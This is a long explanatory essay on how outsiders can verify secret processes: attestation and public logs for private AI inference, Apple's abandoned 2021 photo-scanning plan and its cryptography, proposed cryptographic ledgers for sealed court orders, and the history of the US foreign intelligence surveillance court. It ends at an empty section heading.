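Researchers have found support for some of Apple's claims by testing the service. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) worked out how an iPhone communicates with the servers and used this to send their own queries. The answers did not depend on earlier requests, which fits Apple's promise that the servers keep nothing. Apple also seemed to be serving the same model from December 2025 to early March 2026. Tests like these can detect stored requests that affect later answers, but they cannot rule out that a server keeps copies without using them in its answers.

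The published software is also hard to review. The LessWrong post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that neither Apple nor Meta, which runs a similar service, has fully reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who builds the same source code gets an identical program. Without reproducible builds, reviewers cannot be sure that the readable source produced the program on the servers, so they have to study the machine code.

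The post also describes a weakness that the security firm Trail of Bits found in Meta's service. A malicious server could have given one user a unique encryption key and used it to identify her requests. Apple guards against this by publishing its keys in its log, where everyone could see a key meant for one person.

In 2026, Apple began running some of these requests on Google's cloud. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises another append-only ledger, this one for the hardware, but Apple's devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved. If Apple logged a version that stored users' requests, the users' phones would accept it. Researchers could read that version and raise the alarm, but they would have no say in whether it ran.

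### What the volunteers missed

Several smaller companies offer private inference, in which a model answers a user's prompt inside protected hardware that the company cannot look into. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that outsiders check these services by comparing the hardware's attestation with published fingerprints of the software. Public logs preserve both so that people can later check what ran on a given day.

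In November 2026, an attacker broke into NEAR AI, one of these companies, and ran malicious code inside the protected hardware. The attestation could correctly identify the software, but the software had flaws. A firm called teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every version since July. In August it publicly reported that some control functions needed no password. It missed the two flaws that the attacker combined to exploit those functions. A password would still have helped, but NEAR AI never set one, and nothing obliged it to act on the report.

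At another company, Phala, intruders got into a server that was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. Miller writes that the protected hardware should have stopped them if Phala had used it properly. Another developer had already reported similar problems there.

The reviewers also missed a flaw at Venice, which resells access to models. A researcher known as KTibow found that Venice could replace the key used to encrypt a model's answers and then read them. Four volunteer reviews since March had examined the same code, including one by Miller and two by Juraj Bednar, who builds software for Venice's users. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, argues that breaking an enclave's protection takes either a security bug or active collusion. The Venice flaw was in data sent outside the encryption, so an insider could have exploited it while the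 enclave worked normally.

Miller also runs a daily automated check of the companies' attestations, *Is private inference real yet?*. In May 2026, it listed 22 models, and only one, Venice's, passed every test required for its type. Several others failed only because the service did not respond. According to the site, a pass does not cover who may change the software or whether anyone can rebuild it from source.

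Miller counts only one professional audit of this software, in 2025, and knows of no provider that offers rewards for finding flaws in it. Publishing the code let outsiders read it, but a few volunteers did most of the reading. A log of programs that inspect AI companies would probably attract better-funded readers, since the companies would want to know what the programs did with their data. Users whose conversations were in that data would be more likely to depend on volunteers.

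The checks did have one clear success on 5 May 2026, when a request to NEAR AI for a DeepSeek model went to a Qwen model and the user's software caught the swap. That software, a version of an open-source AI agent called Hermes, also refuses to use a new version of NEAR AI's system until the agent's maintainers have reviewed and accepted its fingerprint. NEAR AI's public log makes this possible, but the log only makes changes public. The refusal comes from the user's software, so anyone who relies on it gives the maintainers a veto over those changes.

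### Published code, unpublished rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published designs for private inference, and OpenAI began testing its version in November 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a related system that checks whether customers are misusing its models. Conversations stay on the customer's equipment, or on OpenAI's equipment encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for signs of misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of each alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic was then requiring business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to use its most advanced models. Anthropic has since begun a trial of a system that lets companies keep their own data, according to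 the Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

OpenAI's privacy-preserving check returns a category and a severity. OpenAI chooses the categories, receives the result and decides whether to act on it. In its announcement, OpenAI does not promise to keep a public log of the software or to publish the rules that trigger an alert. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's team for this work, lists appeals and software updates among the unsolved challenges.

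Even a complete log of the code might reveal little about those rules. A program can be a few readable lines that load a list of forbidden subjects, or an AI model that scores conversations, and report any conversation that matches the list or scores too high. If the list or model is in a separate file, OpenAI could replace it without changing the program's fingerprint. Apple's 2021 plan to scan users' photos relied on a list that users could not read.

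OpenAI could also log a fingerprint of the list or model. Outsiders would then know when it changed, but not whether it had begun to flag, say, ordinary security research. Publishing the model itself would help people avoid detection, because they could test ways around it, and few readers could predict its behaviour from its weights anyway. Customers can learn more than the public because they receive the full alerts. A company that suddenly saw its routine work flagged could tell that the rules had probably changed, and could appeal by choosing to show OpenAI the conversations.

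### Sealed court orders

A log can also record the questions officials ask. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a log for American court orders that require technology companies to hand over users' data. Judges often seal these orders so that suspects do not learn about them, and courts forget to unseal them. Google received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts, and the public knew this only because Google chose to publish the figures.

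Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, suggested attaching a public cover sheet to each sealed order. Frankle and colleagues later used a public ledger and cryptography instead.

1. When a judge issues an order, she posts a commitment to it and the date on which the seal expires.
2. The agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order. To hide which order, it can prove only that the request matches one of a large group.
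3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
4. After the seal expires, the judge can publish the order, and anyone can check it against her commitment.

The researchers built and tested the main cryptographic parts. Their proofs could show that the identifier in a request, such as an email address, matched the one a judge had approved. Each proof was 287 bytes and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to create. Checking one against a group of 1,000 orders took about a third of a second. An agency would need about a gigabyte of storage for the files used to make the proofs. Proving more complicated claims, such as that a company's response stayed within an order, would need further programming.

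They also built a way to publish totals without revealing any single judge's figures. Each judge splits her numbers among 12 appeal courts, much as the three colleagues split their salaries, and the courts compute the total by secure multi-party computation. The tests ran on a single computer with invented figures, and no court took part. The software for the 12 courts added up figures from 1,000 judges in less than 20 seconds. When all the judges took part directly in the computation, it took nearly eight minutes for 300 judges. Questions such as how many courts had issued more than ten orders to Google took tens of minutes. In MIT CSAIL (2018), Smith called the system a "proof of concept" that he hoped court administrators would embrace.

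The zero-knowledge proofs cover requests and responses, not the totals. Multi-party computation adds the judges' numbers correctly, but it does not check them, so the design assumes that courts report honestly. Anyone could still compare the reported number of orders with the number of commitments on the ledger.

The system would make some abuses much harder. Frankle and colleagues cite a Brooklyn prosecutor who was accused in 2016 of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on someone she was romantically interested in. A forged order would have no judge's commitment on the ledger, so she could not have produced a valid proof. But they acknowledge that technology alone cannot make the ledger match real events. An agency and a company working together could post nothing. In that case, Frankle and colleagues rely on a judge to ask for the ledger records if the data becomes evidence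 in a trial.

The proofs don't show whether a judge should have approved the order. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park had earlier proposed similar cryptography for cases where even the law is secret, so the public knows still less about what officials are complying with.

### Questions that have to stay secret for a while

Publishing test questions can let a developer game the test, and questions about building weapons might help a terrorist. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that US officials discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating the cyber risks of frontier models, but do not plan to publish its details. The article accepts some of this secrecy because the tests could also help the government with offensive hacking, but it notes that nobody approves medicines by a secret method.

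As a compromise, the government could post a commitment to its framework before testing a model, then publish the framework a few years later. Nobody would learn the tests early, and officials could not change the pass mark after seeing whose model had failed. The commitment would need to include a long random string, as Frankle and colleagues' commitments do. Otherwise, a developer could hash versions of the framework with different likely pass marks and see which one matched. Officials might also post commitments to several frameworks and later reveal only the most flattering one, but the log would show how many they had posted, so the public could ask to see the rest.

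Delayed release depends on someone releasing the document. Frankle and colleagues' ledger would show when each seal expired, and anyone could then ask the judge to open the order, but the judge could refuse, with or without giving a reason. Whoever sets the rules would also normally choose how long the delay lasts, and could set a release date after everyone responsible had left office.

Delayed publication works better for tests than for searches. An institute can publish its test questions after retiring them, and the results will still be useful for checking whether the tests were fair. Publishing an improper search of a company's logs five years later could help the company sue, but the searcher would still have the answer, just as it would after an emergency approval expired.

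## What did Apple's 2021 photo-scanning plan show about control of a match list?

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that its American customers uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. Experts argued mainly about the list of images the system would look for, which neither customers nor Apple could inspect. Few doubted that the cryptography would hide innocent photos from Apple. Apple dropped the plan without launching the system.

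### How the matching would have worked

Many online services already looked for such images on their own servers, where they could read what customers uploaded. They used perceptual hashes. Unlike the hashes in firmware signatures and public logs, a perceptual hash usually stays the same when someone resizes, crops or re-encodes a picture, so it can recognise a copy. Apple developed its own, called NeuralHash. In a review of the plan's security, Apple (2021) described the process:

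1. Child-safety organisations would compute the NeuralHash of each abuse image they held and send Apple the hashes. In the United States, the supplier was the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).
2. Apple would encrypt the list and build it into the iPhone's operating system.
3. As a photo was uploading, the phone would hash it, compare it with the encrypted list and attach a "safety voucher". This was an encrypted packet holding the result and a low-resolution copy of the photo. The phone could not tell whether the photo had matched.
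4. Apple's servers could open an account's matching vouchers only after the number of matches had passed a threshold, initially 30.
5. The servers would test the small copies with a second, different perceptual hash. If that also matched, an Apple employee would look at them, and if they showed abuse, disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

The comparison uses private set intersection, a family of methods for finding what two lists have in common without revealing the rest. In simplified form, Apple has a secret number α and turns each listed hash x into a point H(x) on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number is easy but working out the number afterwards is infeasible. The phone stores α·H(x) for every listed image, a public point G, and α·G. For a photo with hash y, the phone looks up the entry E at a position that depends on y, picks two random numbers β and γ, and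 computes

Q = β·H(y) + γ·G
S = β·E + γ·(α·G).

The phone encrypts the voucher with the key S and sends Q along with it. Apple multiplies Q by α to get β·α·H(y) + γ·α·G. If the photo is on the list, E is α·H(y), so the result equals S and unlocks the voucher's outer layer. Otherwise, the result does not unlock it. The phone cannot recognise a match because it doesn't know α.

Each outer layer Apple opened would give it one share of a key for the account, as in Shamir's scheme, and Apple would need enough shares to read anything inside. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) calls this a threshold version of the method. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count the matches in an account below the threshold.

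The threshold was there to prevent false alarms. When Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with NCMEC's list, it found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million, a margin it called two orders of magnitude, though the figures make it about 33 times. It then chose a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any account below one in a trillion. If false matches are independent, a library of N photos has an average of λ = N/1,000,000 of them, and the chance of 30 or more is roughly

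e^(−λ) · λ³⁰ / 30!

when λ is small. By this estimate, a customer would need nearly six million photos to reach a one-in-a-trillion risk.

The mathematics works the same way whatever the listed pictures show. In *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*, which Apple published, the cryptographer Benny Pinkas wrote that "no information about non-CSAM content can be revealed" (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). Strictly, the mathematics could guarantee this only for photos that were not on the list. If somebody added the hash of a protest photo, the system would find copies of it just as reliably, and 30 such matches in an account would let Apple see the matching photos.

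### Keeping other pictures off the list

Apple could not check the list, because NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally possess the images. Apple's security review therefore assumed that other pictures might get onto the list, through a mistake or because someone had coerced a supplier. Critics feared that governments would have pictures added to find dissidents.

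Apple first promised that if governments tried to force it to add other images, it would "refuse any such demands," as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Publishes FAQ for Their New Child Safety Features* (2021). Within days, according to ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism*, Apple said it would use only images that clearinghouses in more than one country had supplied, whereas it had earlier named only NCMEC. Apple also made the threshold public.

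Under the new rule, Apple would discard any hash not supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in countries with different governments, so a single government could not add a picture by pressuring its own organisation. But Apple would choose the organisations, and choosing more of them would weaken the rule. With two organisations, only one pair could collude to add a picture, while with ten, any of 45 pairs could.

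Apple also promised to ship the same list to every user worldwide as part of the operating system, so that it could not give one person a special version. It would publish a fingerprint of the list for each release, which customers could compare with the one on their own phones. An auditor could visit Apple to confirm that the list contained only hashes that the organisations had in common. The organisations would only have to vouch for the lists they had sent, without showing the auditor any images or raw hashes.

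The published fingerprint would have exposed a secret change to the list, much as Apple's later log of cloud software does for code. But it would not have revealed what the pictures were. An auditor could have confirmed that two organisations had supplied a hash without learning whether the picture behind it showed a crime. Because there was a single worldwide list, a picture that got onto it despite these checks would have been searched for on every participating phone.

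The human reviewers were probably Apple's strongest safeguard. They would check whether the photos showed abuse, not just whether they matched the list, so a reviewer who saw 30 photos of a protest would not report the customer. Apple argued that a government would therefore have to corrupt the list and also force Apple to change its reviewers' instructions. That makes secret misuse of the system by an outsider much harder, but it helps less if Apple gives in, since Apple employs the reviewers and writes their instructions. By the time a reviewer looked at the photos, Apple could also identify the account and see what had matched.

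### The critics

Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha of Princeton University had built a system similar to Apple's. Mayer told NPR in *Why Apple's Anti-Child Sex Abuse Features Could Be Dangerous* (2021) that they had solved the hard technical problem of matching images privately, but had not found an answer to questions such as "what happens when the Chinese government comes knocking". China was Apple's second-largest market and made many of its devices. Mayer thought Apple had good intentions but no firm answer beyond asking people to trust it. He did not reject the idea outright, but said Apple would need to make technical and procedural changes if it went ahead.

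The computer scientist Steven Murdoch wrote in *Apple letting the content-scanning genie out of the bottle* (2021), on the blog Bentham's Gaze, that cryptography protected some of the system's properties, but only Apple's policy limited it to child abuse images. He noted that the British government might be able to force a change through a Technical Capability Notice, an order under its surveillance law. A promise to refuse such an order is less reliable if refusing is illegal, and a company can at best challenge the order in court or withdraw the product.

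Nearly 100 policy and rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), called on Apple to abandon the plan, according to iClarified's *Apple Delays CSAM Rollout Following Strong Opposition* (2021). EFF warned that the software would open a backdoor to surveillance and censorship around the world. In October 2021, after Apple had paused the plan, 14 computer security experts published *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a detailed critique of client-side scanning in general, meaning any system that searches data on a person's own device. They praised Apple for publishing its design and accepted that the two-country rule made an attack harder, but doubted that Apple could always enforce it. If Russia and Belarus submitted the same hashes, Apple would have to accept them or change its definition of separate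 jurisdictions.

They also pointed out that Apple could change more than the list. It could lower the threshold of 30, or scan photos that the customer had not chosen to upload. Researchers who studied the phone's software could see these changes, but a change to the list would be harder to judge because the law prevents critics from examining abuse images. The researchers concluded that this kind of secrecy is incompatible with accountability.

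Some of the attacks they describe do not require a corrupt organisation. For example, an intelligence agency that wanted to find people with a particular photo of the Tiananmen Square protests could alter a genuine abuse image until its NeuralHash matched the photo's. It could then let the altered image reach two child-safety organisations. Both could add it to their lists in good faith, because the image would be illegal, and phones would then match the protest photo to the listed image.

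Apple's second hash was meant to stop tricks of this sort. The altered image would have to match the photo under both hashes, and Apple planned to keep the second one secret on its servers. Eric Rescorla, who writes the blog Educated Guesswork, noted that this made it less vulnerable, and that Apple could replace it without updating anyone's phone. Replacing the hash is useful against attackers, but it also means Apple could have changed part of the test without leaving any trace in the software that researchers could inspect.

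### Which fears had evidence behind them?

The attacks on NeuralHash were the best supported. Researchers took about two weeks to extract a version of the algorithm that was already in iPhones. Within 48 hours of its publication, anonymous programmers had made pairs of different pictures with the same hash, and they released tools for making more. Abelson and colleagues also cite experiments on other perceptual hashes in which almost invisible changes let 99.9% of images escape detection. These results show that people could have caused false matches or missed ones at the first stage of the check, but not that they could have got past the second hash and the reviewers, which nobody outside Apple could test.

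A different system, China's Green Dam, also provided evidence that a government could broaden a scanner's purpose. From 2009, China required computer sellers to include the program. According to Abelson and colleagues, its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. Green Dam had no secret-sharing, foreign co-signer or independent reviewers, so it is weak evidence of how hard Apple's list would have been to corrupt, though it better shows what an authoritarian government would have wanted from the list.

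Apple's record under government pressure was mixed. It had publicly resisted some demands to weaken its security, but Abelson and colleagues note that it had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data into data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and in 2021 had removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian app store. In early 2025, news reports revealed that Britain had used the power Murdoch named to demand access to encrypted iCloud data. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest iCloud encryption from new British customers.

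As far as the public knows, nobody ever tried to add a protest photo to Apple's list. Apple also never had to choose between its promise and its Chinese business. The claim that the list would inevitably have grown is therefore untested, as is Apple's claim that it would have stayed limited to child abuse.

### Apple's retreat

On 19 August 2021, senior Apple staff told the campaign group Access Now that the feature would not be in the first release of iOS 15, the next version of the iPhone's software. On 3 September, Apple paused the whole plan to collect advice and make improvements, as MacRumors' *Apple Delays Rollout of Controversial Child Safety Features to Make Improvements* (2021) reported.

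Child-safety groups supported the plan. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which keeps a list of abuse images in Britain, had called it a promising step. Thorn (2021), an American group that campaigns against child sexual abuse, criticised the pause because Apple gave no timetable for resuming work. In December 2022, Apple officially abandoned the plan and announced that it would offer customers fully encrypted iCloud backups.

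In August 2023, Apple explained why it had dropped the plan, after Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative, a new child-safety campaign, asked the company to revive it. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote in a reply that the company also gave to *Wired* (Apple, 2023) that scanning everyone's stored data would create new openings for data thieves. He also made the critics' main argument, asking how customers could know that nobody had "reconfigured" a scanner built for abuse images to look for something else, such as signs of their politics. He added that building the system for one government might lead others to require versions for new types of data.

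Apple had tried to answer that question two years earlier with its two-country rule, published fingerprint and audits, and its letter did not explain why those safeguards were inadequate. One of its other reasons fits the plan poorly. Neuenschwander mentioned innocent parents on other platforms who had got into trouble for sharing ordinary photos of their babies, but that danger comes mainly from software that tries to recognise new abuse images. As Mayer had told NPR, systems like Apple's look for copies of pictures already on a list, not for nudity or children.

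Apple's cancellation of the plan satisfied most privacy campaigners, but it was as much Apple's own decision as the plan had been. No legislature voted on either, and the organisations that would have supplied the match list could not stop Apple from cancelling. Apple, which had more than a billion devices in use, wrote the disclosure rule, changed it under criticism and then dropped it. Critics could influence Apple because it had published the design before using it and because customers could switch to other companies.

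### Proving who approved the list

Mayer and Kulshrestha returned with Sarah Scheffler to the questions they had been unable to answer, and looked for ways to let the public check a secret list. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents cryptographic protocols for three kinds of proof, which could be added to existing matching systems.

The first protocol certifies that outside groups have approved the list. Apple would have let an auditor check this on its premises, but under the new protocol anyone could verify the approval without relying on the auditor or Apple. This addresses the fear that a company might quietly stop enforcing its own rule. Like any scheme that requires several parties' consent, it doesn't settle who those parties should be. American law makes that choice harder, because if only NCMEC may hold the images, a civil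 liberties group could approve how the list is compiled but could not look at the images. Abelson and colleagues suggest that countries would need to create a legal safe haven for auditors, as many already do for the organisations that keep the lists.

The second kind of proof shows that a particular lawful picture is not on the list. The operator could prove, for example, that phones were not scanning for a famous photo of Tiananmen Square, without revealing what they were scanning for. This is the most direct answer to the fear of political censorship, but people can only ask about pictures they have thought of. A government might care more about a leaked document or a private snapshot of a dissident meeting. Somebody would also have to decide which pictures qualified for a proof, because if the operator accepted every request, someone who held abuse images could submit them one by one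 and learn from each refusal which were on the list.

The third protocol eventually notifies users whose photos produced a false match. In Apple's plan, a customer whose innocent photos reached a reviewer might never have found out. Even a late notice would let her complain, and a cluster of notices to members of one political movement would be a strong sign of misuse. How well these notices protect against deliberate misuse depends on how the system defines a false match. If someone had intentionally added a protest photo to the match list, the software would have treated any copy on a phone as a correct match.

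Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot fully resolve whether people should trust the list or the software that uses it. Their work still improves the dispute, because the public could ask whether the approving groups were independent and which pictures the operator had declined to rule out, instead of whether to believe Apple. Apple did not discuss the paper in its letter, which came several months after the paper appeared.

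### A public authority with a list

European governments have continued the debate. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law under which a court or an independent authority could order an online service to search for child sexual abuse material. A new EU Centre would maintain databases of indicators, such as hashes, for the services to use. National authorities would supply the Centre with material that a court or independent body had judged illegal.

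This would make the list more accountable than Apple's, because people could identify who had classified an image and a company could not change suppliers on its own. But a company could not cancel the check as Apple did, and a service under an order could not promise its users that it would refuse to comply.

Under the Commission's proposal, an order could also require a service to look for new abuse images and for attempts to groom children in conversations. No list of hashes can find those, so services would need AI classifiers. Proving that a photo is not on a list would then reveal little about what the system might flag, because that would depend on the trained model. Abelson and colleagues had warned in 2021 that scanning would spread from images to text, and the EU's governments had already mentioned terrorism and organised crime when they discussed access to encrypted data. The Commission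 limited its 2022 proposal to crimes against children.

The European Parliament and the Council disagreed about how much scanning to require. In November 2023, Parliament adopted a position that would exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, and limit scanning orders to people or groups under suspicion. In November 2025, the Council dropped compulsory scanning from its position, though it wanted the Commission to reconsider it later. Instead, the Council wanted to make permanent a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules, due to expire in April 2026, that let services scan messages voluntarily. With voluntary scanning, each company would decide whether to scan and, to a large extent, what to look for.

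Child-safety organisations have kept looking for a version that end-to-end encrypted (E2EE) services could accept. In October 2025, the IWF published *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments*. Abelson and colleagues had described how a device could block a listed picture without reporting it to anyone. Even if police controlled the list, they could not use such a system to identify everyone who had a protest photo, but they could stop people from sharing it.

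## What happened when a secret court approved the questions?

Under the European Commission's proposal, a court or independent authority would approve each order to search for abuse images. The United States has used a court in a similar way since 1978, when Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve the surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists. The court, which works in secret, has uncovered or punished serious violations, but for more than nine years its judges let the government collect essentially all the call records of several large phone companies.

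### One side of the argument

The court has 11 members, all federal district judges. The chief justice of the United States picks them for this extra duty for up to seven years, and neither the president nor the Senate has a say. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies, explains that a second court of three judges reviews their decisions and that the Supreme Court can hear a further appeal. In July 2013, the New York Times reported that Republican presidents had first appointed ten of the 11 judges then serving to the federal bench.

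Normally only the government's lawyers appear before the court. Ordinary judges also hear only from the government when it requests a search warrant, but a defendant who goes on trial can see the evidence and argue that the search was illegal. Most people under foreign intelligence surveillance never find out about it. ODNI counts six criminal proceedings in 2025 in which the government gave notice that it meant to use certain information from this surveillance.

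People who only suspect surveillance have trouble getting a court to hear their case. In February 2013, the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they could not prove that the government was likely to intercept their communications.

### What "relevant" came to mean

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush ordered the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect Americans' phone records without asking a court. In 2006, the government moved this programme under the court's supervision. The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an authorised investigation.

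On 24 May 2006, Judge Malcolm Howard signed an order requiring phone companies to send the NSA records of all their customers' calls every day. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The government argued that all the records were relevant because they included terrorists' calls, which the NSA could not find without searching the whole collection.

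Howard's order did not explain why he accepted this argument. Over the next seven years, 14 judges approved the programme 34 times, but none of them wrote a full explanation of this reading of "relevant" until August 2013, when the programme was already public. Jim Sensenbrenner, the congressman who had introduced the Patriot Act, then said that Congress had never meant the word to be read so broadly.

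The government already held everyone's records, so the main protection was a rule about queries. An analyst could look up a number only if an authorised NSA official found reasonable suspicion, based on stated facts, that it was linked to a particular terrorist organisation. The query then returned the numbers up to three contacts away from the first one.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, later showed how far three steps could go. If every phone has 75 contacts, one query reaches

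75 + 75² + 75³ = 427,575 numbers.

The NSA looked up about 300 numbers in 2012. If none of the results had overlapped, there would have been about 128 million of them. The real results would have overlapped a great deal, but all of them went into a separate store. Although the rule for the first lookup was strict, analysts could then search this store without any suspicion about the number they typed in.

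### The alert list

In January 2009, the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been breaking the query rule since the programme began. Every day, the agency automatically compared the incoming records with an alert list of phone numbers. Only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list (about 11%) had met the standard of reasonable suspicion, although the NSA had told the court in its regular reports that all of them did.

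The NSA said its staff had thought the rule covered only records already in the archive, not those still arriving. Judge Reggie Walton replied that this interpretation "strains credulity". He concluded that the NSA had violated the safeguards so often that they had "never functioned effectively". The agency admitted that nobody there had a complete technical understanding of the system.

Walton could have ended the programme, but he let the collection continue and ordered the NSA to get the court's approval before querying each number, except in an emergency. For six months, the judges approved individual queries instead of a general rule. In September 2009, the court let the NSA approve queries itself again. The public learned none of this until the government released Walton's order four years later.

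### When both sides could argue

On 5 June 2013, the Guardian published one of the court's orders, leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Outsiders could now see how the court had interpreted the law.

In January 2014 the oversight board found, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not provide an adequate legal basis for the programme. The majority objected that the records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and that the law let the FBI, not the NSA, obtain records. The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The two dissenting members thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable and wanted to keep the programme with more safeguards.

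The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued. It could prove that the programme affected it because it was a customer of the company named in the leaked order. A district judge in New York ruled for the government even after hearing both sides. But on 7 May 2015, a federal appeals court unanimously reversed him, calling the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". The judges also rejected the argument that Congress had accepted this reading by renewing the law, because many members had not known about it.

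The appeals court's ruling did not bind the secret court, which allowed the programme to continue for a six-month transition. By then, Congress had passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the phone companies and required a judge to approve each number before the government could ask about it.

### Approving procedures instead of targets

Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the judges decide much less about individual cases. Congress passed this provision in 2008 to let the government collect, without a warrant, the communications of foreigners abroad from American internet and phone companies. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator on the Intelligence Committee, told the Senate that "picking targets is entirely up to the government".

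Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the kinds of information they want. They also submit procedures covering whom the agencies may target, how they protect Americans' information, and how they may search what they have collected. The court asks whether these comply with the law and the Constitution, and whether officials are likely to follow them. In the spring of 2025, it approved four certifications. ODNI estimates that the agencies had 349,823 targets that year, up from 291,824 in 2024.

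Americans who write to a target end up in the database too, and analysts can search for them by name, phone number or email address. These searches have caused the most trouble. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2018) found that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated the statute and the Constitution. The court of review largely upheld that ruling in 2019. Even so, the FBI made more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, reports in *FISA Section 702* (2026) that the FBI searched for the communications of protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

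The number of FBI searches for Americans then fell steeply, from 2,964,643 in 2021 to 119,383 in 2022 and 57,094 in 2023, according to The Record, a news site. One large cyberattack investigation accounted for much of the 2021 total, but the FBI had also tightened its rules. In 2024, Congress wrote many of those rules into law. FBI staff must now record a reason for each search and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer beforehand, and the Justice Department must audit every search. ODNI counts 5,518 searches in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025.

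### The searches nobody counted

The court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) notes that auditors examined 4,732 searches for Americans under the new law and found that only 31, or about 0.7%, lacked a proper basis. But it also describes a tool that let FBI staff search for people without going through this system.

1. The user chose an FBI case file or the account of a foreign target.
2. The tool listed everyone who had communicated with the target. A drop-down menu also showed how often each person appeared.
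3. The user picked someone from the list and read that person's messages.

The FBI had treated the third step as filtering the results of an earlier search, but in February 2025 Justice Department lawyers concluded that it was a new query, with the chosen person's account as the search term. If that person was American, the user should have recorded a reason and obtained approval. The lawyers had no historical data to check whether those searches had complied, and the FBI turned the tool off.

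Nobody knows how many searches the audits missed. If the tool had run 500 such searches for Americans, half of them without a good reason, the error rate would have been 281 out of 5,232, or more than 5%. An auditor can check every record correctly and still report a misleading rate if the software does not record every search that should be counted.

Small changes to software caused other violations. According to the court's opinion, a coding error in a November 2020 update stopped one FBI system from deleting certain emails and chats on time. The system wrongly kept about 72 million items, and staff opened 130,514 of them after they should have been deleted.

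The court objected to filtering tools again on 17 March 2026, in a ruling that is still classified. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) confirmed that the judge had raised concerns about tools used by the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. It also relayed a New York Times report that the court had ordered the agencies to redesign them, because narrowing the results to one American's messages amounts to searching for that American. If so, the official search totals for 2025 are probably too low as well. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports that only 28% of the searches the FBI counted returned information, down from 38% the year before.

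### The law expired and the collection continued

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026, but Congress postponed the date. The House of Representatives passed a renewal in April that would have run until 2029, but on 5 June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The House rejected a short extension on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day.

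The surveillance continued after the law lapsed, because the law lets the agencies keep collecting until the court's latest yearly approval runs out. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives that date as 17 March 2027. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a hearing in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, although he feared that companies might begin to refuse. The law's expiry date gave Congress less leverage than it seemed to, because the judges' approval lasted nine months longer than the law.

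The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to read Americans' messages. A proposal to require one failed in the House on a 212–212 vote in 2024. Intelligence officials say a warrant would slow urgent investigations and stop analysts from following hunches. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reported that, as of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill.

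Lawmakers have been debating this without a public version of the March ruling. In April, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to release it within 15 days, in a letter quoted in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Wyden's office. The administration did not do so. On 3 June, Wyden told his colleagues to read his classified summary in a secure room before voting.

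### How the 2015 reforms have worked

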